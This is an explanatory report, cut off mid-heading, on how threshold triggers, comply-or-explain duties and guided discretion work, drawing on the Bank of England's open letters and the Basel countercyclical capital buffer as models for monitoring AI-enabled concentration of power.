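# Comply-or-explain duties and guided discretion as trigger designs for monitoring AI-enabled concentration of power

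## Three ways to respond when an indicator crosses a threshold

A threshold trigger is a rule that attaches a consequence to an indicator passing a stated value. Bank supervisors, health authorities and finance ministries use such rules, which differ mainly in how much choice they leave the responding official. Some force a response. Others treat the crossing as information the official is free to ignore. A third kind falls between these, leaving the decision to the official but requiring them to justify it. The best known example is the comply-or-explain duty, which requires following a standard or stating publicly why not. Anyone who wants to monitor AI-enabled concentration of power, in which a few people hold a growing share of economic, political or military power because of their control over AI, faces the same design choice.

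### The Bank of England's open letters

Britain has applied a rule of the in-between kind to inflation since 1997. The government gives the Bank of England a target of 2% for the yearly rise in consumer prices. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, which affects interest rates on mortgages and business loans. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must send an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister.

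According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the ministry's collection of this correspondence, the Governor has to cover five things:

- why inflation has moved away from the target, and the outlook for it
- what the committee is doing in response
- the horizon over which the committee thinks it right to bring inflation back
- the trade-off it has made between inflation and swings in output
- how the approach meets the government's objectives for monetary policy

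The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the committee's next meeting, so the committee has time to agree on a strategy before the Governor has to describe it. The Governor has seven days if the inflation figure comes out after a meeting has begun but before the minutes appear, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026), which covers Chancellor John Healey's October 2026 instructions. If inflation is still more than a point off target after three months, the Governor writes again.

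The published inflation figure alone determines whether a letter is due. Recent letters from the Governor, Andrew Bailey, show that this duty is only loosely connected to what the committee does with the interest rate. In September 2025, with inflation at 3.8%, Bailey (2025) reported that the committee had held Bank Rate at 4%. By the letter of 18 December, inflation had fallen to 3.2%, still outside the band, and Bailey (2025) reported a cut to 3.75%. War in the Middle East then drove up energy prices. Bailey (2026) wrote on 30 April about inflation of 3.3%, and the committee held the rate. Another letter followed on 17 September 2026, after a reading of 3.1% for August. The committee held again by six votes to three, with the minority wanting a rise to 4%, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England holds interest rate at 3.75 pct* (2026).

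The committee raised the rate in November by eight votes to one, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month. The rule required no letter at that meeting because three months had not yet passed since the September letter. The committee answered the breaches of the band in this period with three holds and a cut. Inflation reached 3.6% in October, according to Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026), so another letter is due in December unless the next reading drops sharply.

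### Automatic triggers, open discretion and the rules in between

An automatic trigger is a threshold trigger whose consequence follows without further decision. The duty to write the letter is an example. Under open discretion, a decision-maker (the person or body that must respond) sees the indicator and may do anything or nothing, with no benchmark to meet and no duty to account for the choice. The committee does not have quite this much freedom over Bank Rate, because it sets the rate to meet a published target and the Governor must explain a large miss.

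The middle group contains several designs that are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is by what happens if the decision-maker does nothing and says nothing. The table applies that test to inflation rising above 3%. The duty-to-explain entry simplifies the real rule, and the other entries are invented variants.

| Design | The rule once inflation passes 3% | Result if the committee does nothing and keeps quiet |
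|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Bank Rate rises by a quarter point | Bank Rate rises |
| Presumption of action | Bank Rate rises by a quarter point unless the committee makes a public case against it | Bank Rate rises |
| Duty to explain | The committee chooses the rate and must publish its reasons | Bank Rate stays put and the committee is in breach |
| Published benchmark | The committee chooses the rate, and a public formula gives a suggested one | Bank Rate stays put and anyone can see the gap |
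| Open discretion | The committee chooses the rate | Bank Rate stays put and outsiders learn nothing |

A presumption of action makes action the default once the indicator crosses the threshold, and anyone who wants inaction must justify it. Its force depends on who judges the justification. If a court or a parliament can reject the reasons given, the presumption is close to an automatic trigger that allows exceptions. It amounts only to a duty to explain if the decision-maker is the sole judge, because they can accept any reason.

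Under guided discretion, decision-makers use their own judgment, but a published benchmark suggests what to do. The design need not require them to explain their decisions. The pressure on them comes from others being able to see how far a decision departs from the benchmark. Designers can also add a duty to explain, which requires decision-makers to account for the difference.

The open letter is only the "explain" half of a comply-or-explain duty. A company can comply with a code that calls for independent directors by appointing some. The committee cannot comply with the inflation target in the same way, because it influences inflation with a delay and does not control it. The Governor therefore explains a result, and no standard specifies the interest rate that the committee should have chosen. This matters for monitoring because officials can attribute a bad outcome to events abroad,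 but if they must explain why they did not take a specified step, they have to address that step.

Every design that relies on explanation also needs people who will read the explanation and can impose consequences if it is poor. Bailey addresses his letters to the Chancellor and copies them to the chair of the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that examines the Bank's work. The Chancellor replies in public. In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, accepted the Governor's account of why inflation was high and offered the Monetary Policy Committee her full support, but spent most of her letter on the government's growth policies (HM Treasury, 2025).

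The audience learns nothing from boilerplate, a stock explanation that would fit any case. Bailey's letters contain some. The passage on how the committee chooses its horizon, which lists factors from the persistence of shocks to the structure of the economy, is nearly word for word the same in September 2025, December 2025 and April 2026. The passages on causes are far more specific. In the April letter, Bailey gave the pump price of petrol before and after the outbreak of war (130 and about 157 pence a litre) and explained how higher gas prices would feed into household bills and food prices.

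### False alarms, missed alarms and credibility

A false alarm occurs when an indicator crosses the threshold but the feared development is not under way. A missed alarm occurs when the development is under way but the indicator stays short of the threshold, or crosses it and nobody acts. For the Bank, the feared development is inflation that sustains itself because firms and workers expect it and set prices and wages to match. A jump in the price of diesel can push the index above 3% without any such change in behaviour. Wage-setting could also start to shift while the index is still at 2.8%.

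The two errors are hard to tell apart even in hindsight. In September 2025 Bailey expected the rise in inflation to be temporary, with a peak of 4.0% that month. Inflation went no higher than 3.8%, and by December Bank staff were forecasting a return to near 2% from the following April. These figures suggest a false alarm, but interest rates were high enough throughout to hold back spending, so the Bank's own policy may have stopped a real problem from developing. The energy shock then arrived before the April figures could settle the question. Any warning system is hard to score for the same reason, because a successful response prevents the problem that would have shown the warning was right.

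Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A band of half a point around the target would catch trouble sooner but would also produce more letters when nothing was wrong. Designers also cannot count on knowing in advance how often a threshold will be crossed. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be more than a point from target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time, but the Governor did not have to write the first letter until ten years after the system began. Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) covers the evidence to MPs in which the Bank recalled this history. More recently the economy has changed while the threshold has stayed the same, and inflation has been well above target for much of five years.

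Missed alarms often result less from poor measurement than from inaction bias, the tendency to delay because acting has immediate drawbacks while the harm from waiting comes later or falls on others. Raising interest rates is a standard example, because borrowers feel the increase within months, while the benefit is avoiding a later problem. Professor David Aikman told a UK parliamentary committee that the general difficulty is taking decisions that are painful in the short term but in society's long-term interest. He thought an independent central bank was still the best way to handle it.

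Inaction bias can look just like sensible patience from outside. In September 2026 the committee had reason to wait because higher energy prices had so far had little effect on wages and other prices. Bailey also pointed out that holding the rate was itself a kind of tightening, because people had expected cuts that year that the committee had not made. Seven weeks later the committee raised the rate, although evidence of knock-on effects was still limited, because it judged that enough inflationary pressure was already on the way. An outsider cannot tell from the votes alone whether the wait reflected good judgment or reluctance, and needs the committee's reasons as well.

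A warning system is credible when outsiders justifiably believe that its warnings will have consequences. If they expect a response that will not come, they have been misled, and if a response would come but nobody expects it, the warning deters no one. Central bankers use "credibility" for a related idea, the belief that a bank will hit its target. Britain has done much better on that measure since the Bank of England became independent. The Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) gives average inflation of 2.5% since independence, against 7.3% in the thirty years up to 1997. These figures give little reason to credit the letters with the improvement, because the letter requirement began in the same year as the Bank's freedom to set interest rates, and no letters were written in the first decade.

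### What makes an automatic trigger brittle

An automatic trigger seems like the natural way to counter inaction bias because it removes the opportunity to delay. But it is brittle, and can fail badly if the indicator, the situation or the people involved don't behave as its designers assumed.

Indicators contain errors. In 2025 the Office for National Statistics, which compiles the inflation figures, found that it had overstated April's rate by 0.1 percentage points because of faulty data on vehicle tax. The published figure was 3.5%, so a letter was due either way, as HM Treasury noted. In August 2026, when inflation was 3.1%, the same error would have triggered a needless letter, because the correct figure of 3.0% would not have been more than one point above the target. A needless letter takes a few days of staff time, but an automatic rule would raise interest rates before anyone had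 found the mistake, at a much greater cost to households and firms.

Different situations can produce almost the same reading. Inflation was 3.2% in November 2025, the figure the committee had in December, and 3.3% in March 2026, the figure it had in April. In November inflation was falling, and part of it came from taxes and regulated charges that were due to drop out of the comparison. Another part came from food prices, where butter, beef, chocolate and coffee, together a tenth of the food basket, were adding nearly two percentage points to food inflation. In March inflation was rising because of an energy shock of unknown length. A rule that raised Bank Rate whenever inflation passed 3% would have treated the two alike, and would have forced an increase in December, when the committee saw reason to cut. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) also repeats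 the warning in the committee's instructions that trying to force inflation back after a shock may make output needlessly volatile.

People who dislike a consequence will also look for ways around it, and they will look harder if it is harsher. They can dispute the measurement, or move the indicator without touching the underlying problem. Bank staff estimated, for example, that measures in the 2025 Budget, including cuts to the levies on energy bills, would lower inflation by about half a point in the second quarter of 2026. Nothing suggests that the Treasury designed those measures to spare the Governor a letter, but half a point is easily enough to do so. People can also rewrite the rule. The Chancellor resets the committee's instructions every year, whereas many other countries review theirs perhaps every five, as the Bank pointed out to MPs. Successive chancellors have left the one-point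 band alone, partly because crossing it only requires them to exchange letters with the Governor.

### Why attach thresholds to signs of concentrated power

Running a large company, a ministry or an army has so far required the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. The concern about AI-enabled concentration of power is that AI systems could do much of these people's work, so whoever controls the systems would need the consent of far fewer people. This concentration could happen through a coup or through a long series of steps that each look ordinary, such as a merger, a defence contract or an agency's decision to hand its casework to a supplier's model.

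People are prone to inaction bias when change is this gradual, because no single step seems to call for a confrontation. Each step may also leave the people who might object a little weaker. A threshold agreed in advance for an indicator such as one firm's share of computing capacity would determine when somebody has to respond. Agreeing on it early would also mean that possible objectors still have some say over where it is set.

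The conditions that make automatic triggers brittle are worse for concentration of power than for inflation. No statistical office publishes a monthly figure for power. A firm's growing market share may mean that it is escaping control, or only that it sells a better product. If a finding that power is concentrating is correct, the people who stand to lose from it also have the most means to contest it. Open discretion is difficult too, because by the time officials must decide whether to act, they may depend on the same firms for the tools they work with.

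## Why having to give reasons could change a decision

A duty to explain inaction makes doing nothing more burdensome for the decision-maker. It improves decisions only if the burden is light when inaction is right and heavy when it is wrong. If the burden is always light, the decision-maker behaves as before, apart from writing the explanations. If it is always very heavy, they act on every alarm, as they would under an automatic trigger.

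### A worked example

Suppose 30% of alarms are true. Society loses 10 if the decision-maker ignores a true alarm and 4 if they act on a false one. Only the decision-maker knows whether an alarm is true. They lose 6 by acting, perhaps through lost revenue or a fight with a powerful firm. They lose only 5 by ignoring a true alarm, because the rest of the harm falls on other people.

Under open discretion the decision-maker never acts, because 5 is less than 6 even when the alarm is true. An automatic trigger makes them act on every alarm. The two designs do about equally badly, since society loses an average of 3.0 per alarm under open discretion and 2.8 under the trigger.

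A duty to explain inaction adds a loss of only 1 for the decision-maker when the alarm is false, because they can point to the evidence. It adds a loss of 4 when the alarm is true, because they have to defend a bad case to people who may see through it. They would now lose 5 + 4 = 9 by ignoring a true alarm and 6 by acting, so they act. They still ignore false alarms, because they lose 1 by explaining and 6 by acting. Society's only loss is the burden of those explanations, which averages 0.7 per alarm.

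Boilerplate undoes this. If a stock excuse costs only 0.5, ignoring a true alarm costs 5.5, and the decision-maker goes back to never acting.

| Design | True alarm | False alarm | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open discretion | Ignores it (5 against 6) | Ignores it | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |
| Automatic trigger | Acts | Acts | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Duty to explain, bad excuses costly | Acts (6 against 9) | Explains (1 against 6) | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
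| Duty to explain, boilerplate accepted | Excuses inaction (5.5 against 6) | Excuses inaction | 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 |

The last row assumes that the same stock excuse also works for false alarms. This is the worst result in the table, because society suffers all the harm of open discretion plus the burden of the paperwork.

These figures treat the 6 as a private loss, such as business that moves to a competitor. If society loses it too, the working duty still does best, but only narrowly, with an average loss of 2.5 against 3.0 under open discretion and 8.8 under the automatic trigger. With the original figures, open discretion does better than even a working duty if fewer than about 9% of alarms are true, because explaining all the false alarms causes more loss than acting on the few true ones prevents.

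### The general condition

Let *a* be the decision-maker's cost of acting and *h* the harm they bear from ignoring a true alarm. Let *x* be the cost of excusing inaction when the alarm is true, and *y* the cost of explaining it when the alarm is false. The decision-maker acts on true alarms if *h* + *x* is greater than *a*, and leaves false ones alone if *y* is less than *a*. The duty therefore produces the right decision in both cases when

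*x* > *a* − *h* and *y* < *a*.

In the example, *x* must be more than 1 and *y* less than 6. A flat charge of 2 for every decision not to act would meet both conditions, and nobody would have to read an explanation. A flat charge can work because the decision-maker already bears some of the harm, and so has a reason to act on true alarms that doesn't apply to false ones. Any charge between *a* − *h* and *a* works, which is a range of width *h*.

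The range closes if the decision-maker bears none of the harm. Then *x* has to be above 6 and *y* below 6, which is possible only if readers can tell a good explanation from a bad one. If the decision-maker gains from the development they are supposed to stop, *h* is negative and the gap between *x* and *y* has to be wider. A company would be in this position if it had to respond to signs of its own growing power, and so would a government that benefits from that power.

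The cost of explaining depends on how readers respond. Suppose any explanation costs 0.5 to draft, and readers impose a penalty of 5 when they judge one to be bad. If they catch 70% of bad excuses and wrongly condemn 10% of good explanations, the expected cost is 4 for a bad excuse and 1 for a good explanation, as in the example. Boilerplate costs only the 0.5 to draft because readers never penalise it. If the decision-maker bears none of the harm, a penalty of 5 is too small to make them act on real alarms, even if readers catch every bad excuse. With the 70% and 10% rates, the penalty would have to be between about 7.9 and 55. Above 55, fear of wrongful blame would make the decision-maker act on false alarms too.

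### Escape clauses in economic theory

Economists have studied this problem as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) uses something close to the flat charge. It starts with a government tempted to raise output with surprise inflation. Firms and workers anticipate this when they set wages, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra output. The government can solve that problem by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker responds too little when a shock hits output.

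In Lohmann's model, the government keeps the power to override or dismiss the banker, but suffers a loss if it uses that power. It sets the size of the loss in advance. Firms and workers then set wages, a shock arrives, and the banker chooses a policy. The government overrides the banker only if it would gain more than it would lose. The banker can therefore ignore the government's wishes after a small shock, but after an extreme one gives way just enough that an override isn't worthwhile. The government thus gets flexibility without having to use its power.

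In this model, the best cost of overriding the banker is above zero but finite. If overriding had no cost, the government would do it whenever it liked, and appointing a strict banker would achieve nothing. If overriding were impossible, the banker would respond too weakly even in a crisis. The cost is the same whatever the size of the shock, so it deters overrides in ordinary cases and allows them in extreme ones only because the government has more to gain from overriding in extreme ones.

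Both sides in Lohmann's model can see how bad the shock is. Halac and Yared (2020) drop that assumption in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*. A principal, such as a company's head office, delegates a spending decision to an agent, such as a division manager. Only the manager knows how valuable the spending would be, and the manager always wants to spend somewhat more than head office would. Head office can't use payments to correct this bias, so it instead limits the amounts the manager may choose. It can also pay to verify the manager's information, and verification always reveals the truth.

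Under fairly weak conditions, the best rule without verification is a spending cap. If verification is cheap enough and worth using at all, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The manager may spend up to the cap or ask for a review. If the review shows a great enough need, head office grants the amount it would have chosen itself. Otherwise, it punishes the manager for asking.

Reviewing only the large requests gets the amount right in the cases where the cap would do most damage, and it stops managers with modest needs from claiming large ones. Halac and Yared also prove that reviewing everyone is never optimal, however cheap reviews are. Head office can instead offer a low amount without a review. Managers who accept it may spend slightly less than head office would have chosen, but that loss is smaller than the saving in review costs.

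When reviews cost more, though, head office may do better to review only middling requests and let the largest through unchecked. But managers with middling needs could claim the largest amount to avoid a review, so head office has to set that amount higher than even those managers would want. It must also stick to this wasteful arrangement afterwards. Halac and Yared show that if head office can't bind itself in this way, the ordinary escape clause is best whenever reviews are worth having.

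The same reasoning should apply to a decision-maker who is biased towards delay rather than spending. They could wait freely up to a threshold but would have to prove their case to wait longer. Halac and Yared also consider an agent so biased that they always want the maximum, which makes any freedom below the cap worthless. The best rule is then one fixed amount, with exceptions for agents who can prove a greater need. The decision-maker in the worked example is close to this extreme because they never act if left alone, so the theory supports a presumption of action, with exceptions for alarms that a competent judge has found to be false.

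Real escape clauses vary in how much proof they require. Until 2010, Germany's fiscal rule allowed temporary deviations in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could cover most recessions. Since then, the clause has applied to natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament has to approve its use and a plan to repay the extra borrowing.

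### What people do when they expect to justify themselves

The worked example assumes that the decision-maker already knows whether the alarm is true. Often they don't, and a duty to explain might then help by making them think harder. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) uses the example of intelligence analysts who have to judge whether a country is building nuclear weapons. Some evidence looks the same whether the country is or not. Pressure that only makes analysts quicker or slower to sound the alarm moves their threshold, which reduces either missed or false alarms but increases the other. To reduce both, accountability has to change the information analysts use or how they process it.

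Having to give reasons sometimes changes a decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. They suggest treating thought as an internal dialogue, in which people who expect to justify a choice rehearse the conversation. The effect then depends on whom they imagine talking to and whether they have already made up their minds.

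An earlier experiment shows all of this. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, described as conservative or did not describe. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before taking a stand, and the rest did so afterwards. Coders rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7, giving 1 to a one-sided statement and 3 to one that recognised a conflict between two considerations.

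Among the people who wrote first, those facing someone with unknown views averaged 2.05 for complexity, against 1.56 for those who answered anonymously. They seem to have tried to anticipate objections from any direction. People who knew the other person's politics gained less in complexity and moved their opinions towards that person's. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, people expecting to face a liberal averaged 5.48, those expecting a conservative 4.36 and those who answered anonymously 4.80.

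Accountability had the opposite effect on people who took a stand first. Their thoughts scored between 1.32 and 1.47, compared with 1.64 for anonymous participants who also took a stand first, because the accountable participants spent their effort on reasons why they were right. Everyone knew before taking a stand whether they would have to justify it, so the warning alone was not enough to make people more self-critical. They also needed a chance to think before committing themselves.

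These differences are modest, since even the most thoughtful group scored well below 3. The four issues also had no right answers, so the scores can't show whether more complex thinking was more correct. In other experiments that Tetlock and colleagues describe, which come closer to testing judgment, people who expected to justify themselves were less overconfident in their predictions and less attached to first impressions.

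Researchers disagree about how often accountability helps. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgment. He thinks people need to expect questions from an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) are more positive. Their review of 266 experiments, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, found many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, but warns that the findings do not always carry over to public bodies. The two views are easier to reconcile if accountability often makes people take more care but only sometimes makes them more accurate.

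Evidence from people at work supports some of this caution. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could push them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information.

Many explanation duties call for reasons after the decision has been made, which is the order that made people defensive in the laboratory. At the Bank of England, for example, the committee agrees on a strategy and the Governor then describes it. Repeated explanations may make this worse, because someone who publishes reasons for inaction in March has a position to defend in June, when the indicator is higher. Tetlock and colleagues recount a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when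 their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A tough audience makes it riskier to give a bad excuse, but it can also make it harder to admit that the last excuse was wrong.

### What the audience has to be able to do

In Halac and Yared's model, the head office pays for a review and learns the truth. Under a duty to publish reasons, readers have to do the checking, and they may lack the data, time or expertise. This can weaken the duty even before the reasons are written, because a decision-maker who expects readers to be confused has little reason to prepare for close scrutiny. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, measures how accountable people feel partly by whether they think the person judging them has enough expertise.

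Readers who can't judge the substance of an explanation may instead check whether it has the right sections and followed the right procedure. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that this kind of accountability becomes a ritual, in which people make a show of rigour to deflect awkward questions. Companies have had decades to practise this under corporate governance codes. A partial remedy is to ask for explanations that later events can contradict. Outsiders could check Bailey's September 2025 forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0%, but not his standard passage on how the committee chooses its horizon.

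Even an expert audience achieves little if it can't impose consequences. The Governor's letters carry no fixed penalty, and if the Chancellor accepts the reasons, the matter ends for three months. The consequences can take other forms, such as a damaged reputation or a hostile hearing in Parliament, but the decision-maker has to expect them. A decision-maker who doesn't may not even use the official excuse. Halac and Yared (2014) point out that some countries use formal escape clauses to suspend their fiscal rules, while France and Germany abandoned theirs less formally in 2003.

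The audience's expectations also affect how strongly a duty to give reasons restrains a decision-maker. The theory of fixed exchange rates offers a parallel. Devaluing hurts a government politically, which should limit devaluations to emergencies. But if workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, which makes the existing rate harder to defend and can push the government into devaluing. Boilerplate could spread in a similar way. Once most explanations are empty, readers stop looking for good ones, and the next decision-maker has no reason to write one.

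The audience must also be independent of the decision-maker. Germany's requirement of parliamentary approval is a weaker outside check when the government has a dependable majority, because such a government can usually win the vote. A decision-maker can also control its audience indirectly, through funding, appointments or access to information. A regulator that relied on a company's AI models to analyse the company's own reports would have trouble catching a bad excuse, and might not want to punish one. In the worked example, this would reduce both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, and the published explanations might not reveal it.

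The economic theory and the psychology differ somewhat on what the audience should be like. In the models, the decision-maker has to know that a bad excuse will leave them worse off, so the audience should be predictable. In the experiments, people thought most carefully when they could not predict what the audience wanted to hear. A published standard of evidence can satisfy both conditions if the readers who apply it have no known preference for action or inaction. Several audiences with opposing interests might also work, since an explanation written to please one of them would have to withstand criticism from the others.

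## The Basel buffer guide for banks

When the Governor writes to the Chancellor, he explains a miss that the Bank of England could only partly control. Bank regulators' duty is closer to comply or explain, because a public formula suggests an exact setting for a tool they do control, the countercyclical capital buffer. This buffer is extra capital that banks must build up during a credit boom and can use when losses arrive. Economists have compared European authorities' buffer decisions since 2015 with the formula and found almost no connection.

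### What the buffer is for

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, so losses reduce it before they reach depositors and other creditors. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital, measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. After heavy losses, a bank near the minimum may cut its lending to stay above it. If many banks do this at the same time, businesses that depend on credit fail and the banks lose more money.

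The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, designed the countercyclical capital buffer after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the Committee gives the main aim as making sure that banks as a group can keep lending through the stress that follows a boom. The buffer may also slow the boom by making credit more expensive, but the Committee treats this as a side benefit.

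Each country's authority sets the buffer, normally between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately. The authority decides whether to require the buffer, but a bank that falls short of it automatically faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and staff bonuses.

That decision is prone to inaction bias. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, point out that it is hard for an authority to restrain a credit expansion because many people benefit while it lasts.

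### Computing the guide

The Committee's guide turns credit data into a suggested buffer in three steps. The authority first divides the country's private credit by its GDP over the past year. Private credit means all the debt of households and non-financial companies, including bonds and loans from abroad. The Committee chose this broad measure partly because banks can suffer in a boom that other lenders financed. The broad measure also prevents lenders from lowering the indicator by moving loans out of the banks.

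The second step estimates the ratio's long-run trend, because credit tends to grow faster than the economy as a financial system develops. The Committee uses the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical tool that draws a smooth line through a series. If *y* is the actual ratio and *g* the trend, the filter chooses the values of *g* that minimise

Σ(*y*ₜ − *g*ₜ)² + λ Σ[(*g*ₜ − *g*ₜ₋₁) − (*g*ₜ₋₁ − *g*ₜ₋₂)]².

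The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between them. With λ at zero the trend matches the data, and with a very large λ it becomes a straight line. Economists commonly use 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles. The Committee uses 400,000 because credit cycles last longer. The filter is one-sided, so the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, because an authority has no later data when it makes its decision.

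The third step subtracts the trend from the ratio to get the credit gap, and converts the gap into a buffer:

- zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less
- 0.3125 × gap − 0.625 if the gap is between 2 and 10 points
- 2.5% of risk-weighted assets if the gap is 10 points or more

A gap of 6 points is halfway between the thresholds, so it gives half the maximum: 0.3125 × 6 − 0.625 = 1.25%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital.

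The table applies the formula to the Committee's British data.

| Quarter | Credit (£bn) | GDP (£bn) | Ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Guide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 1,437.3 | 1,171.5 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 1,488.3 | 1,186.5 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 2006 Q1 | 1,708.1 | 1,271.4 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31 |
| 2007 Q1 | 1,929.5 | 1,343.9 | 143.6 | 133.3 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
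| 2009 Q1 | 2,458.9 | 1,435.8 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5 |

The Committee dates the British crisis to the third quarter of 2007. The guide would have turned positive three years before the crisis and reached its maximum one year before it, leaving just enough time for the notice period.

### Why the Committee did not make it a rule

The last row of the table shows why an automatic rule would have been dangerous. By early 2009 British banks needed to use their capital to absorb losses, but the credit-to-GDP gap was at its widest, partly because GDP was falling. A rule would have kept the buffer at 2.5% when the authority should have released it. The Committee tells authorities to use other evidence when deciding whether to release the buffer, such as banks' losses and signs of stress in financial markets.

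The Committee chose the thresholds by looking at past crises. It wanted the gap to pass the lower threshold at least two to three years before a crisis but stay below it in normal times, and to reach the upper one before any major crisis. The thresholds worked well for the United States, Britain and Ireland. They would have missed Germany's 2007 crisis, where the gap averaged about −11 points in the year before, and Japan's 2008 crisis, before which it averaged about −6. The Committee attributes both misses to international exposures, which a measure of domestic borrowing doesn't capture. The guide would also have called for extra capital in Germany in the late 1990s. No full crisis followed, but German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards, so this may not have been a false alarm.

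The Committee concluded that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". An authority may therefore choose a different buffer, provided it explains the choice publicly. The Committee softened this duty by allowing authorities to emphasise any other information they think relevant, and by saying that the guide need not have a dominant role in either the decision or the explanation. It expects authorities to comment publicly at least once a year, and more often when they change the buffer or their outlook shifts.

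### What European authorities have to publish

The EU put the buffer into law with Directive 2013/36/EU. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, then added detailed instructions in Recommendation ESRB/2014/1. ESRB's *Guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014) describes the system as "guided discretion" and asks each authority to do the following every quarter:

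- calculate the credit gap and the benchmark buffer with the Basel method
- calculate an additional gap and benchmark if another method would suit the national economy better, and choose one benchmark as the official guide
- publish the ratios, gaps, benchmarks and data sources
- publish, where available, at least one measure each of overvalued property, credit growth, external imbalances, the strength of banks' balance sheets, private debt burdens and mispriced risk
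- explain any departure from the standard calculations or from the chosen guide

Under the Directive, authorities set the buffer in steps of 0.25 percentage points, so a formula result of 1.31% would in practice become a buffer of 1.25% or 1.5%.

The Recommendation itself imposes a comply-or-explain duty. Every three years, authorities must report what they have done to follow it and justify in detail any inaction, departure or delay. The ESRB's General Board then decides whether the justification is adequate. The heads of the national central banks have votes on this board, and in most countries the central bank sets the buffer. The board is therefore expert, but many of its members are judging their own institutions and those of their peers. The Recommendation provides no penalty for a poor explanation.

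An authority also has some influence over the standard it must follow or explain departing from, because it can add its own benchmark and choose that as the guide. It must justify setting the buffer at zero when the guide is 1%, and also setting it at 1% when the guide is zero. If it does nothing while the guide is at zero, it has nothing to explain, even if other indicators look worrying.

### Whether authorities follow the guide

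Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, found that the credit gap was not crucial to authorities' decisions, a result they call a puzzle. Authorities seemed instead to respond systematically to house prices and to loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. Herz and Keller estimated the probability of a decision with a logit model, using only countries that had activated the buffer at some point. This leaves out the countries that never acted, which matter most for studying inaction.

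*From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) includes those countries. It covers the EU, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023, with up to 725 quarterly observations from 29 countries. The main model gives each country its own baseline and tests whether its buffer rises and falls with the guide. If authorities adopted the guide, a one-point rise in the guide would go with a rise of about one point in the buffer. Döme and Sigmund also tested other possible influences in models without the separate baselines.

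| Factor | Estimated effect on the buffer (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Guide one point higher two quarters earlier | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Guide one point higher four quarters earlier | −0.004 | 0.12 |
| Banks do not help to fund their supervisor | +0.41 | 0.22 |
| Authority has a policy of holding a buffer in normal times | +1.02 | 0.08 |

The standard errors are small enough to rule out an effect close to one. Together, the credit gap and the ratio of credit to GDP accounted for about 5% of the variation in buffers. The guide and a policy of holding a buffer in normal times together accounted for 44%, but this is partly true by definition, because countries with such a policy have already decided to hold a buffer.

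In Döme and Sigmund's basic test, none of the ESRB's recommended measures of credit growth, property prices or external balances had a significant effect on the buffer. They conclude that authorities don't rely on these indicators either. However, in versions of the test without a separate baseline for each country, which also compare countries with each other, faster growth in household loans went with a significantly higher buffer. An extra ten percentage points of growth over two years was associated with a buffer 0.25 to 0.4 points higher. These versions cover only 19 or 20 countries, but they suggest that authorities pay some attention to household borrowing.

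Buffers were 0.4 to 0.6 points higher, depending on the model, where banks did not help fund the supervisor. This raises the possibility that banks influence supervisors who depend on their money. But Döme and Sigmund also found that supervisors without bank funding were more likely to depart from the guide and to adopt a standing buffer. How closely an authority follows the guide is therefore a poor measure of how well it resists pressure.

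### Who makes the decision

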